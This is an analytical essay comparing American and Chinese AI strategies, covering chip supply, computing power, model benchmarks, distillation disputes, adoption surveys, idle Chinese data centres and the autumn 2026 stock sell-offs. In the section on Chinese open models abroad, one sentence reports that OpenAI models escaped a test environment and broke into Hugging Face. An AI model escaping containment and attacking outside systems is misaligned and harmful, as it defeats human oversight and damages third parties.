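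China has a lot of electricity, but not all of it is available for AI. Factories use a great deal, and power generated in Inner Mongolia can't reach a data centre in Shanghai without transmission lines. China's state-owned grid companies can build those lines ahead of demand, whereas the fastest way to get more advanced chips would be to buy them from abroad, which Washington restricts. China can therefore overcome a shortage of power, America's main problem, more easily than its own shortage of advanced chips.

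### How to separate choice from constraint

A strategy is a choice if a company would follow it even when it had other options. To tell whether Chinese companies chose theirs, researchers need cases in which those companies gain or lose access to something and their response shows what they prefer.

| What Chinese companies do | It was probably a constraint if | It was probably a choice if |
|---|---|---|
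| Spend less on AI infrastructure | They spend more once they can buy good chips | They leave available chips unsold |
| Train smaller models | Well-funded developers train larger models once they have enough chips | They keep training small ones |
| Charge low prices | Many customers leave when prices rise | Customers stay, but companies keep prices low anyway |
| Publish their models | They keep their best models private once they can serve customers themselves | They keep publishing even when they lead |

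Tencent's spending in 2025 and 2026 is the strongest evidence that Chinese companies were constrained, and DeepSeek could soon provide more. If DeepSeek gets tens of thousands of advanced chips and trains a much larger model, a lack of money and chips was probably holding it back. If it spends its new capital on something else, its smaller models were at least partly a choice. Its pricing already looks like a choice, if Liang's leaked account is accurate.

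Sales of the H200 will be harder to interpret. If Nvidia has licences but sells few chips, Beijing may be discouraging purchases, or Chinese companies may prefer other chips. Interviews with buyers and the wording of official instructions would help show which explanation is right. Researchers could also compare companies that depend heavily on government contracts with those that sell mainly to consumers. If only the government's suppliers avoid American chips, official pressure is the more likely reason.

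A long fall in share prices would also help test explanations of the American strategy, because it would make it more expensive for companies to raise money without changing their beliefs about AGI. If their spending then fell sharply, easy finance had probably been supporting much of it. If they kept spending, customer demand or confidence in AGI would be a better explanation, and their private revenue forecasts would help show which.

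The November rule offers an earlier test of what limits Chinese investment. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. If finance or weak demand is the main limit, Chinese companies with the most overseas computing power should cut their 2027 spending by about as much as other Chinese companies. If chips are the main limit, they should cut it more, unless they can get enough replacements at home.

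## Which strategy is ahead so far?

The American strategy has produced the best AI models and far more computing power, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models while spending much less. Neither country clearly leads in spreading AI through its economy, because surveys conflict.

### A small gap on a ranking

Lee reports that Stanford HAI put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, with each country leading some rankings. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, so the extra money may seem to have bought almost no lead in performance.

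A percentage gap between scores can be misleading, though. The testing firm Arena shows people two models' answers, asks which they prefer and turns the votes into scores like those of chess players. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 1,679 on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. K3's score was only 3% higher, but the standard chess formula gives its chance of winning a direct comparison as

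1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 57%.

Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap and leave the 57% unchanged.

Easy tests also hide differences, because every good model scores near the top. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
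| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

CAISI combined all its results into one score per model, 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by roughly 13. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

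V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier on the tests in DeepSeek's report, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. A developer can report the tests that suit its model, and a model may have seen public test questions during training. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to beat China, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results.

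Kimi K3's results were just as uneven. It came first in front-end coding but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math questions, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models score close to 90%.

### Four months or nine?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), used an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests. On that index, every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models followed three to fourteen months later. On hacking skills alone, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models in 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark,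 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July briefly made China's lag look much shorter. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and analysts quoted by Shen in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the gap could narrow to weeks. But government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the overall lag at four months or more, and probably six. He added that each month now matters more because models are improving faster.

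American companies pulled ahead again in September and October with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese developers released mainly small, fast models during this period, and that people in China began asking whether the country's models were finished. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests, placing fourth in the world and three points behind the best closed model. Franzen (2026) noted in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it was also ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

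By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), presumably because newer American models had come out. The apparent gap therefore depends heavily on which country last released a model.

Hacking is one skill on which a Chinese model has nearly caught up. On 8 December the UK institute reported that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, while anyone can download K3.1 Pro. The tests were new, so the result isn't directly comparable with K3's poor results in July. The June release of Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, suggests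 a lag of about four months on this skill.

K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That is about as much as some of the best American models and at least twice as much as earlier Chinese ones. One reason for the high cost is that it used 150 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with a median of 87 million. If other Chinese developers also need this much computing power to approach the frontier, they may lose part of their price advantage.

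In late November, the analysts Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and Parekh expected the lag to grow to as much as nine months. They pointed to American efforts to cut Chinese developers off from advanced chips and the outputs of American models.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The developer gets good training material without having to work out how to create it. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict.

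On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and calls this industrial espionage.

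Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official says in the article that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

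Moonshot says K3 improved because of changes to its design. Goujon and colleagues report that one of these changes made training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra computing power. 佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro can't have depended on distillation, because Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their defences. But Moonshot could have collected answers from American models earlier, and the defences may not stop everyone.

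Test results don't settle the question either. A model trained on another model's answers might do well on familiar problems and badly on new ones, which is roughly what CAISI found with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But training on problems that resemble public tests would produce the same pattern. To measure the effect of distillation, researchers would need to know which customers were collecting answers and what they did with them. American developers can identify some of these customers but see little of how they use the answers.

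Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because the student model learns from answers its teacher can already give. This could help explain why Chinese models are only months behind but haven't advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's index.

### Who uses AI more?

CSIS researchers Gray and Gary compared three surveys of AI use that point in different directions.

| Survey | Who it covers | What counts as use | China | United States |
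|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations | Using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents in Greater China and North America | Regular use for work, with or without personal use | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age population | Using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The percentages differ partly because a company counts as a user even if only one department has a chatbot. If 100 companies each have 100 employees, and 10 employees at each company use AI, a survey of companies would find 100% adoption and a survey of employees would find 10%. In the SAS survey, the United States was also slightly ahead in the share of organisations that had fully implemented generative AI.

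Some of these figures are also out of date. Microsoft's percentage implies about 150 million working-age Chinese users in late 2025. By September 2026, ByteDance's Doubao chatbot alone had 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Use may have grown very quickly, Microsoft may have undercounted, or many Doubao users may not be of working age. No survey in the table measures how much more people produce with AI, the outcome that matters most to both governments.

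China has a clearer lead in factory robots, with 2,027,200 in operation in 2024 against 393,700 in the United States. That is more than five times as many, but only about a quarter more per person. Most factory robots repeat programmed movements and don't need a language model, so the robot count reflects automation more than AI use. Still, a factory with many robots has more equipment that AI could improve.

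The United States leads in cloud computing, which makes it easier for a company to add AI to its existing software. Gray and Gary think China's low rate of cloud adoption will make it harder to spread and upgrade AI there. Goujon and colleagues add that a programme like AI+ will need many more data-centre chips, because agents that carry out long tasks use a lot of computing power. The chip shortage therefore also slows China's adoption of AI, the part of the race it has emphasised most.

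### Chinese models abroad

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, people downloaded Chinese models about 2.2 billion times in 2025, 41% of the total, according to Goujon and colleagues. American models had about 1.6 billion downloads, or 31%. Alibaba's Qwen had more than 1.4 billion, compared with 544 million for Meta and 484 million for DeepSeek. These figures leave out closed models like ChatGPT, and one company's servers may download the same model many times.

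Some American companies use Chinese models for simple tasks and keep expensive American ones for difficult work. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by making models from Zhipu and Moonshot its engineers' default. Open weights also proved useful in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Safety restrictions blocked the Hugging Face staff's requests for help from closed models, so they ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own computers to contain the attack.

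Researchers also use Chinese open models widely. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists use them at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies do too. American patents almost never mention Chinese models, although they often mention American ones. Companies may leave Chinese models out to avoid legal or political trouble, so patents probably understate how much American businesses use them.

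It is unclear how much lasting influence this gives China. Companies can switch models far more easily than hardware, and many already use several models. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence, which may bring in revenue but could make their models less popular abroad. Chinese companies also sell very little cloud computing for AI outside China, and Goujon and colleagues expect a chip shortage to limit these companies in foreign markets until 2030.

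### How close is China to making its own chips?

China is furthest behind in advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres as Huawei and SMIC have for 7-nanometre chips.

Huawei's output in 2027 depends mainly on the yield, which is the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work, and on how much of China's 7-nanometre capacity goes to AI chips instead of phones. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough processors for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips with poor yields and a quarter of the capacity, or for more than 6 million with a 50% yield and half the capacity. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025.

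Chip counts overstate Huawei's position because each Nvidia chip is more powerful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make 4 million AI chips in 2027, which would supply 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year, down from 5% in 2025. With the same computing power per chip, 6 million would supply about 3%. Huawei falls further behind even as its production grows because Nvidia is expanding faster and improving its chips. The article argues for keeping export controls, but it deliberately uses high estimates of Huawei's production.

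Memory could limit Chinese production even more. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 85% of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The United States has banned sales of this memory to China. The Chinese memory maker CXMT aims to start mass-producing it in 2026 but has not yet shown it can. If China made processors for 6 million chips and CXMT could supply memory for only 2 million, most of the processors would go unused.

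China is doing better in less advanced technology. It made 40% of the world's older types of chips in 2025, up from 32% in 2023. These chips control cars, appliances and robots. Its five largest chipmaking-tool companies have grown about 36% a year since mid-2024, while sales in China by the five biggest foreign suppliers have fallen slightly. But foreign companies still sell about three-quarters of the tools China buys, and they could seriously disrupt its chipmaking by refusing to maintain those tools.

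China also still depends on American chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Legal sales could matter more. The think tank IAPS estimates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that selling China the maximum permitted number of H200s would raise its total AI processing power by over 250% from the level projected for 2026. Beijing wants independence, but one American policy decision could still more than triple China's computing power.

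The United States depends on China too. China controls much of the supply of the raw materials, magnets and batteries that robots and other devices need. Chinese companies also supply the data centres being built around the world. InnoLight, which makes the optical parts that carry data between servers, earned nearly 95% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026.

### Two futures for computing power

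Rhodium Group has estimated how American policy could change the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad. Under a permissive policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under a strict policy, Washington would stop smuggling and overseas rentals and withdraw licences for the H200.

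| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would roughly double the gap in 2027, because Chinese factories couldn't replace the lost chips in time. By 2030 the result depends much more on China's own production. If Chinese chipmakers struggle, strict rules would leave the United States with 17 times as much computing power as China instead of 5 times. If they succeed, strict rules would raise the US lead only from 3 times to 5 times.

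If Nvidia's Jensen Huang is right that strict controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, the realistic choice may be between strict rules with fast Chinese growth and permissive rules with slow Chinese growth. These estimates put the 2030 gap at 5 to 1 in both cases, but strict rules would give the United States a larger lead in the years before then. Those years matter most to supporters of controls who expect AI to start improving itself soon. If controls have little effect on Chinese production, strict rules also produce the larger gap in 2030.

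Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. It also argues that either policy would work only if the United States enforced its rules against smuggling and unregulated rentals.

Chinese models came closer to the frontier even as the gap in computing power grew. American companies spent about five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Chinese developers used their chips more efficiently, rented or smuggled others, and distilled American models. If Washington closes off most of these alternatives, the gap in models may not keep shrinking.

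### Anthropic's case for protecting the lead

In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that computing power matters more than any other ingredient of AI. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better training methods. As AI takes over more of the research, those chips would also let the developer build its next model faster. A lead in computing power would then grow into a lead in algorithms that rivals couldn't easily copy.

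Anthropic accepts that Chinese researchers are very good and that their models are probably only several months behind. It attributes their success partly to smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. It thinks the US might "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" by 2028 if Washington acts against all three.

The paper describes two versions of that year. In the first, American models are one to two years ahead, and China can't match a major American advance until 2029 or 2030. Democratic countries have time to set rules for AI and defend their computer systems against new kinds of attack. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world, which gives Beijing influence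 over the countries that buy it.

Anthropic prefers an American lead mainly because it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for surveillance and repression, which have so far required many human enforcers. It also thinks a large lead would make AI development safer.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from much of what it recommends. It sells closed models at high prices and competes with cheap open Chinese models. Restricting Chinese developers' access to chips would weaken those competitors, and a ban on distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in research. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic had expressed similar concerns about authoritarian governments before, but the parts that outsiders can check deserve more weight.

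Its estimate of Huawei's output matches the Council on Foreign Relations figures, and Chinese executives have complained about a shortage of computing power. The forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead is much harder to check. It assumes that enforcement works, that Chinese chipmakers remain years behind and that more efficient training can't make up for fewer chips.

The next year should provide some evidence. The November export rule restricted overseas computing power, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. If Anthropic is right about how much these routes matter, Chinese models released in late 2027 should trail American ones by clearly more than the present four to nine months. A model released this winter would provide little evidence, because its developer probably did most of the training before the rule took effect.

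## How could each strategy fail?

The American strategy would fail if AI companies earned too little to repay what the industry has spent on them. China's could fail if local governments built computing centres that nobody wants while its best developers invested too little to keep up. Sharp falls in share prices in both countries in the second half of 2026 give some early evidence of how each failure might begin.

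### How an American bust would spread

OpenAI and Anthropic earn only about a quarter of the revenue needed to repay this year's capex, so investors are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. If growth slowed, share prices would probably fall first, because investors can sell shares much faster than companies can sell half-built data centres. Lenders would then ask for higher interest.

Small companies that rent out chips would feel this first. Suppose one buys $1 billion of chips, using $200 million of its own money and borrowing the other $800 million over five years at 8%. Its loan payments are about $200 million a year. If customers pay it $350 million a year, and electricity and staff cost $100 million, it has $50 million left. If rental prices then fall by 20%, it is $20 million short. It could sell new shares, but at a much lower price, and payments on a new loan of the same size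 and length at 12% would be about $222 million a year.

The company would probably cancel its next order of chips. If many companies did this at the same time, Nvidia would sell less and builders would lose contracts. Lenders would also sell the chips they had seized, pushing rental prices down further.

Chip companies would bear some of the losses, because they have promised to support their own customers. *The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a planned OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the data centre's lease and power costs, and OpenAI agreed to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia therefore faces the risk the Federal Reserve described, that it will have to pay out just as its sales fall.

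Cytera accepts that such deals can help worthwhile projects get built, and he doesn't regard them as an accounting trick. But he worries that investors can't tell how much demand would exist without them. He wants regulators to make companies disclose their guarantees, and banks to test their loans against lower rental prices and customer defaults.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Something like the start of this sequence happened after Alphabet reported its results on 28 October. Its revenue had grown 25% in a year and its cloud revenue 103%, but its shares lost about an eighth of their value in a day. According to 凤凰网, pessimists pointed to its negative free cash flow and its long-term debt, which had risen from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. Optimists estimated that its new investments were earning about 20%, well above its cost of capital. Both could be right, since a project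 that earns 20% a year takes several years to pay back its cost.

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index of American shares that includes most of the big technology companies, fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its 6 October record. The broader S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). During trading that day, Nvidia was down 9%, the rival chip designer AMD 15% and CoreWeave 12%, while Amazon and Alphabet were down only 2–2.5% (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). Investors seem to have been much less worried about companies that can pay from their own profits.

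Many blamed politics, as the Democrats had just won the midterm elections and voters had backed limits on data centres. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028. Others blamed interest rates, which had risen since late summer, or doubted that AI would earn enough. Microsoft had also tightened its oversight of some projects that smaller companies were building for it.

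Unlike a shortage of customers, towns blocking new data centres would make existing ones scarcer and could let them charge more. Yet shares in three data-centre operators, Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, each fell more than 14%. Investors were probably valuing them mainly for the centres they planned to build and for their ability to borrow.

By 21 November the Nasdaq was 18% below its record, after the worst week for American shares since the early days of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Ma (2026), in *The AI bust is a growing threat to China's economy*. It recovered part of the loss, but on 4 December it fell nearly 2%, leaving it about 12% below its record. Nvidia fell 7.36% the same day. EconoTimes, in *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*, attributed the falls to doubts about whether AI sales could cover the infrastructure bills.

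### How much American growth depends on data centres

A long fall in investment would hurt people who own no technology shares. Gray and Gary of CSIS report that the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, excluding information-processing equipment and software. In the first quarter of 2026, AI capital spending accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in total demand, according to the Caixin essay on China's weaker AI investment.

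These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger. The CSIS category includes ordinary office computers and software. The United States also imports many of its servers, so part of any cut would fall on factories in Asia. And without the boom, some of the money and workers would have gone into other things.

But economic growth depends on the change in spending, so companies could slow it without abandoning AI. Capital Group expects the big American companies' capex to rise by $366 billion this year, a little over 1% of American GDP. If they spent the same total in 2027, data centres would add nothing to growth. A cut of a third would subtract about $260 billion, or a bit less than 1% of GDP, before allowing for imports.

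### Electric cars and solar panels

China has been through a different kind of boom and bust in other industries. When Beijing names a priority, provinces and cities redirect their funds towards it, and private investors and founders follow. According to Wang, about 500 electric car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easy local production licences, and roughly 400 of them closed once subsidies began to shrink in 2020.

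The industry's total profits also fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, according to Gray and Gary, who attribute the low profitability partly to competition for state support, 80% of which comes from local governments. Solar-panel makers and their suppliers went through similar price wars.

For the country, the results were much better. The surviving carmakers had become very good at cutting costs, and in 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang concludes that the system is very effective at building an industry but earns poor returns. She sees the same pattern starting in AI. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, and the price war between their developers cut the cost of using models by more than 90%. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or cancelled their registration in the past two years.

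The comparison works better for models than for data centres. A carmaker with too many cars can ship them to Brazil or Thailand, and a developer with a cheap model can sell access to it abroad. A city can't export a half-empty computing centre, and few foreign customers want to rent one with mediocre chips.

In August the economist Sheng Songcheng warned local officials against treating AI as a replacement for property. Housebuilding and related industries employed tens of millions of people and created a lot of demand for furniture and appliances, while a centre with a thousand AI chips needs only a few dozen staff. Land sales to developers used to support city budgets, but cities often have to subsidise computing centres. By Sheng's figures, governments and their investment companies provide about 35% of investment in computing centres.

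### Are China's data centres empty?

Chinese and foreign reports often describe the country's AI data centres as mostly idle. The figures vary widely because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 71.4% occupied, June 2026 | Space in server racks that holds equipment |
| 36.8% used, 2025 | Hours of AI chip time used, out of the hours available |
| Under 30% used | Useful work done by AI chips, compared with their advertised capacity |
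| Up to 80% idle | Data centres of every kind; the method is unclear |

The 71.4% is a national figure that Yicai quoted in an editorial, and a rack can be full of servers that nobody uses. The 36.8% comes from a government research institute, which counted about 1.4 billion chip-hours used in 2025 out of 3.8 billion. The figure of under 30% comes from an executive at Tencent's cloud division, according to Huxiu's *中国智算中心GPU利用率不足30%* (2026). He multiplied two estimates: the chips are busy about 50% of the time, and they run at about 60% of their rated speed when they are. By that method, a centre whose chips were always busy would still score only 60%, so his figure doesn't mean that the chips are idle 70% of the time.

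The claim that up to 80% of data centres sit idle appeared in a JPMorgan report. The Shanghai news site Guancha objected that the figure mixes ordinary data centres with ones built for AI. The site also noted that a badly connected group of 1,000 chips may do less work than a well-tuned group of 200.

Everlyn and colleagues dispute that China's data centres are empty. They agree that vacancy is high and that landlords compete hard on price, but they find that companies are building and filling AI data centres very quickly. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered capacity, nearly all of it rented. GDS and VNET, two big landlords, signed 1.3 GW of large orders in the first half of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its database to investors, who have more reason to buy it if China's market looks interesting, but the orders are hard to reconcile with the claim that the data centres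 are empty.

Idle and busy data centres mostly have different owners. According to a commentary in the Economic Daily, a state newspaper, the big internet companies run their own chips at full capacity and the three telecoms operators make a profit overall. Most of the idle capacity belongs to traditional and small data centres and to companies owned by local governments. Many of them built capacity before looking for customers. Meanwhile, one leading developer ran so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers.

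Some of the idle capacity could still be useful. One centre raised its use above 80% after the supplier's engineers tuned the system. A centre whose chips can't run large models has a much bigger problem, and a remote centre may respond too slowly for chatbots, even if its electricity is cheap.

Chinese officials have recently become more worried. In July a People's Daily commentary argued that modest spare capacity leaves room for future growth. In October Xi Jinping, visiting Inner Mongolia, said he worried most about disorderly development, in which everyone rushes into an industry and then out again. On 25 November the Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, opened an article on computing power by quoting his warning.

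The Study Times article criticised local governments for grabbing land and resources as an "entry ticket" and for buying mid-range and low-end chips without finding out what customers needed. It warned that centres that never earn enough could leave local state companies with long-term debts and even cause financial risk. Yicai replied the next day that many local companies had invested as though a computing centre were a rental property with a steady income. It blamed the incentives of local officials, who gain tax revenue and economic growth from new buildings.

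### A crash in Chinese shares

The STAR 50, an index of large technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell 43% between late July and late November. It includes many chip designers and hardware makers but not Alibaba or Tencent. By late October the fall had wiped out about $480 billion, according to *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times.

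Traders blamed the 40% fall in the STAR 50 on high share prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States would ban Chinese equipment from its data centres, but no single event set it off. At the peak, STAR 50 companies traded at nearly 250 times annual earnings. After the fall they still traded at about 100 times, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100. Shares in the optical-parts makers InnoLight and Eoptolink fell by about 60% as Washington moved towards a ban.

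Biren's shares fell again on 25 November, by 24.7%. That was also the date of the Study Times article, but the fund manager KraneShares blamed the wider slump in Asian AI shares and the announcement of an investigation into Shanghai's party secretary, who had promoted the city's technology industry, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026).

Small investors own much of the Chinese market, so ordinary savers took many of the losses. One business owner in Hainan told Reuters he had bought shares in the robot maker Unitree because state-backed funds owned part of it. Its shares have since halved. Ma reports that Yardeni Research, an American investment firm, thinks Xi wants savers to move their money from property into shares to fund AI. Another crash makes that shift harder.

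Beijing's response may make it even harder for start-ups to raise money. Regulators made it easier for companies to buy back their shares and discouraged new listings and large share sales. Limiting new shares helps support prices, but Zhipu, MiniMax and the companies still waiting to list depend on selling them. Well-known developers can still raise money privately, as DeepSeek did in October.

Investors in Chinese AI could lose money even if the technology proves important, as many buyers of British railway shares did in the 1840s. Xinhua's *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026) rejects talk of a bubble, pointing out that more than 30% of large industrial companies use AI and asking why foreign governments would try to contain a merely speculative industry. But export controls show only that Washington considers the technology important.

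### Would China's system cope better?

Cytera thinks China has an advantage in a long downturn. State banks can refinance weak projects, officials can direct purchases towards Chinese suppliers, and strategic companies can survive when American investors would demand cuts. He accepts that this wastes money and that banks may keep hopeless projects alive. He thinks the United States may innovate faster in a boom, but China would keep gaining experience after its competitors stopped building.

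According to the Caixin essay, American companies may overinvest and suffer a crash like the one after the dot-com boom, while China may invest so little that its technology becomes permanently obsolete. By this reasoning, some duplicated and inefficient state projects are acceptable if China is to catch up.

Both arguments depend on where state money goes, and so far relatively little has gone to model developers. State banks could keep a half-empty data centre in Gansu open through a downturn without helping DeepSeek. To protect developers as well, Beijing would have to make its national AI fund several times larger.

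The idle centres also weaken Caixin's case for more spending through public bodies. They show that China can overinvest in ordinary computing power while underinvesting in the advanced kind. After the November export rule, extra money can't easily buy advanced chips from abroad. It could still pay for chip factories, memory and power lines, where a shortage of patient investors is a more plausible obstacle.

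Caixin's fear of falling permanently behind may also be overstated. Chips improve quickly, so a country that waits two years gets more computing power for the same money. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the spending. The fear is more reasonable if AI soon speeds up its own development, because a country that waited might then never catch up.

### Who would pay, and what would be left?

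In the United States, shareholders, including people with pension savings in index funds, would take the first losses. Bondholders, private lenders and life insurers would follow. The government would lose some tax revenue, but taxpayers would pay for a rescue only if the government chose one.

In China the losses would be harder to see. A state bank that extends a bad loan doesn't have to record a loss that year, so savers and taxpayers may bear the loss gradually through lower returns or poorer local services. Founders could suffer quickly, because investors have begun to enforce their buy-back clauses, and founders who can't pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors, according to Wang. Guidance from China's Supreme Court requires investors to exercise their buy-back rights within six months, which gives them a reason to act before a company can recover.

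How much of the investment would still be useful depends on what the money bought.

| Investment | How long it stays useful | Who could use it after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines and power stations | Decades | Homes, factories and later data centres |
| Buildings and cooling | About 20 years | New owners with newer chips, if the location is good |
| AI chips | About two to six years | Anyone who can rent them out for more than the electricity costs |
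| Open-weight models | Months at the frontier, longer for routine work | Anyone |
| Closed models | The same | Whoever buys the company or its weights |

Suppose a company spends $65 on chips that last five years and $35 on a building that lasts 20. After three years, the chips should still be worth $26 and the building about $30, for a total of $56. If better chips have made the old ones worthless by then, the company has only the building's $30. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year, and Sheng warns that old AI equipment can lose almost all its value within a few years.

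China's grid companies plan to spend more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) by 2030, and most of what they build will be useful even if AI disappoints. American AI investment is also funding power plants and grid connections, but a larger share goes into chips. After an American crash, customers could rent computing power cheaply, but only until the chips wore out.

### How a bust in one country would affect the other

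An American bust would affect China first through trade. Spending by foreign technology companies has increased China's electronics exports, and InnoLight earns nearly all its revenue outside the mainland. If OpenAI's valuation collapsed, investors would probably also value DeepSeek and Moonshot less, since American valuations helped justify theirs. Chinese companies couldn't simply rent the idle American chips, because the November rule restricts large rentals. Alibaba and Tencent might slow their spending because they felt less pressure to keep up, unless Beijing saw a chance to overtake the US and told state companies to build more.

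The autumn offers some evidence about the other direction, because the fall in Chinese shares didn't quickly change what the largest companies in either country spent. The STAR 50 began falling in late July, but the Nasdaq kept rising until its record on 6 October. Alibaba and Tencent were also spending heavily between July and September, while Chinese technology shares were collapsing.

Price competition could do more damage to American spending. If Chinese developers had too much capacity and too few customers at home, they would probably cut prices and sell abroad, as Chinese carmakers did. If this forced OpenAI and Anthropic to halve their prices and customers used no more AI than before, the two companies' combined annualised revenue would fall from $105 billion to about $52 billion. Repaying this year's American capex would take more than seven times that amount. Widespread bankruptcies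 among Chinese developers would instead make it easier for American companies to keep their prices high, because they would face fewer cheap rivals.

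## Does the difference make a dangerous race more likely?

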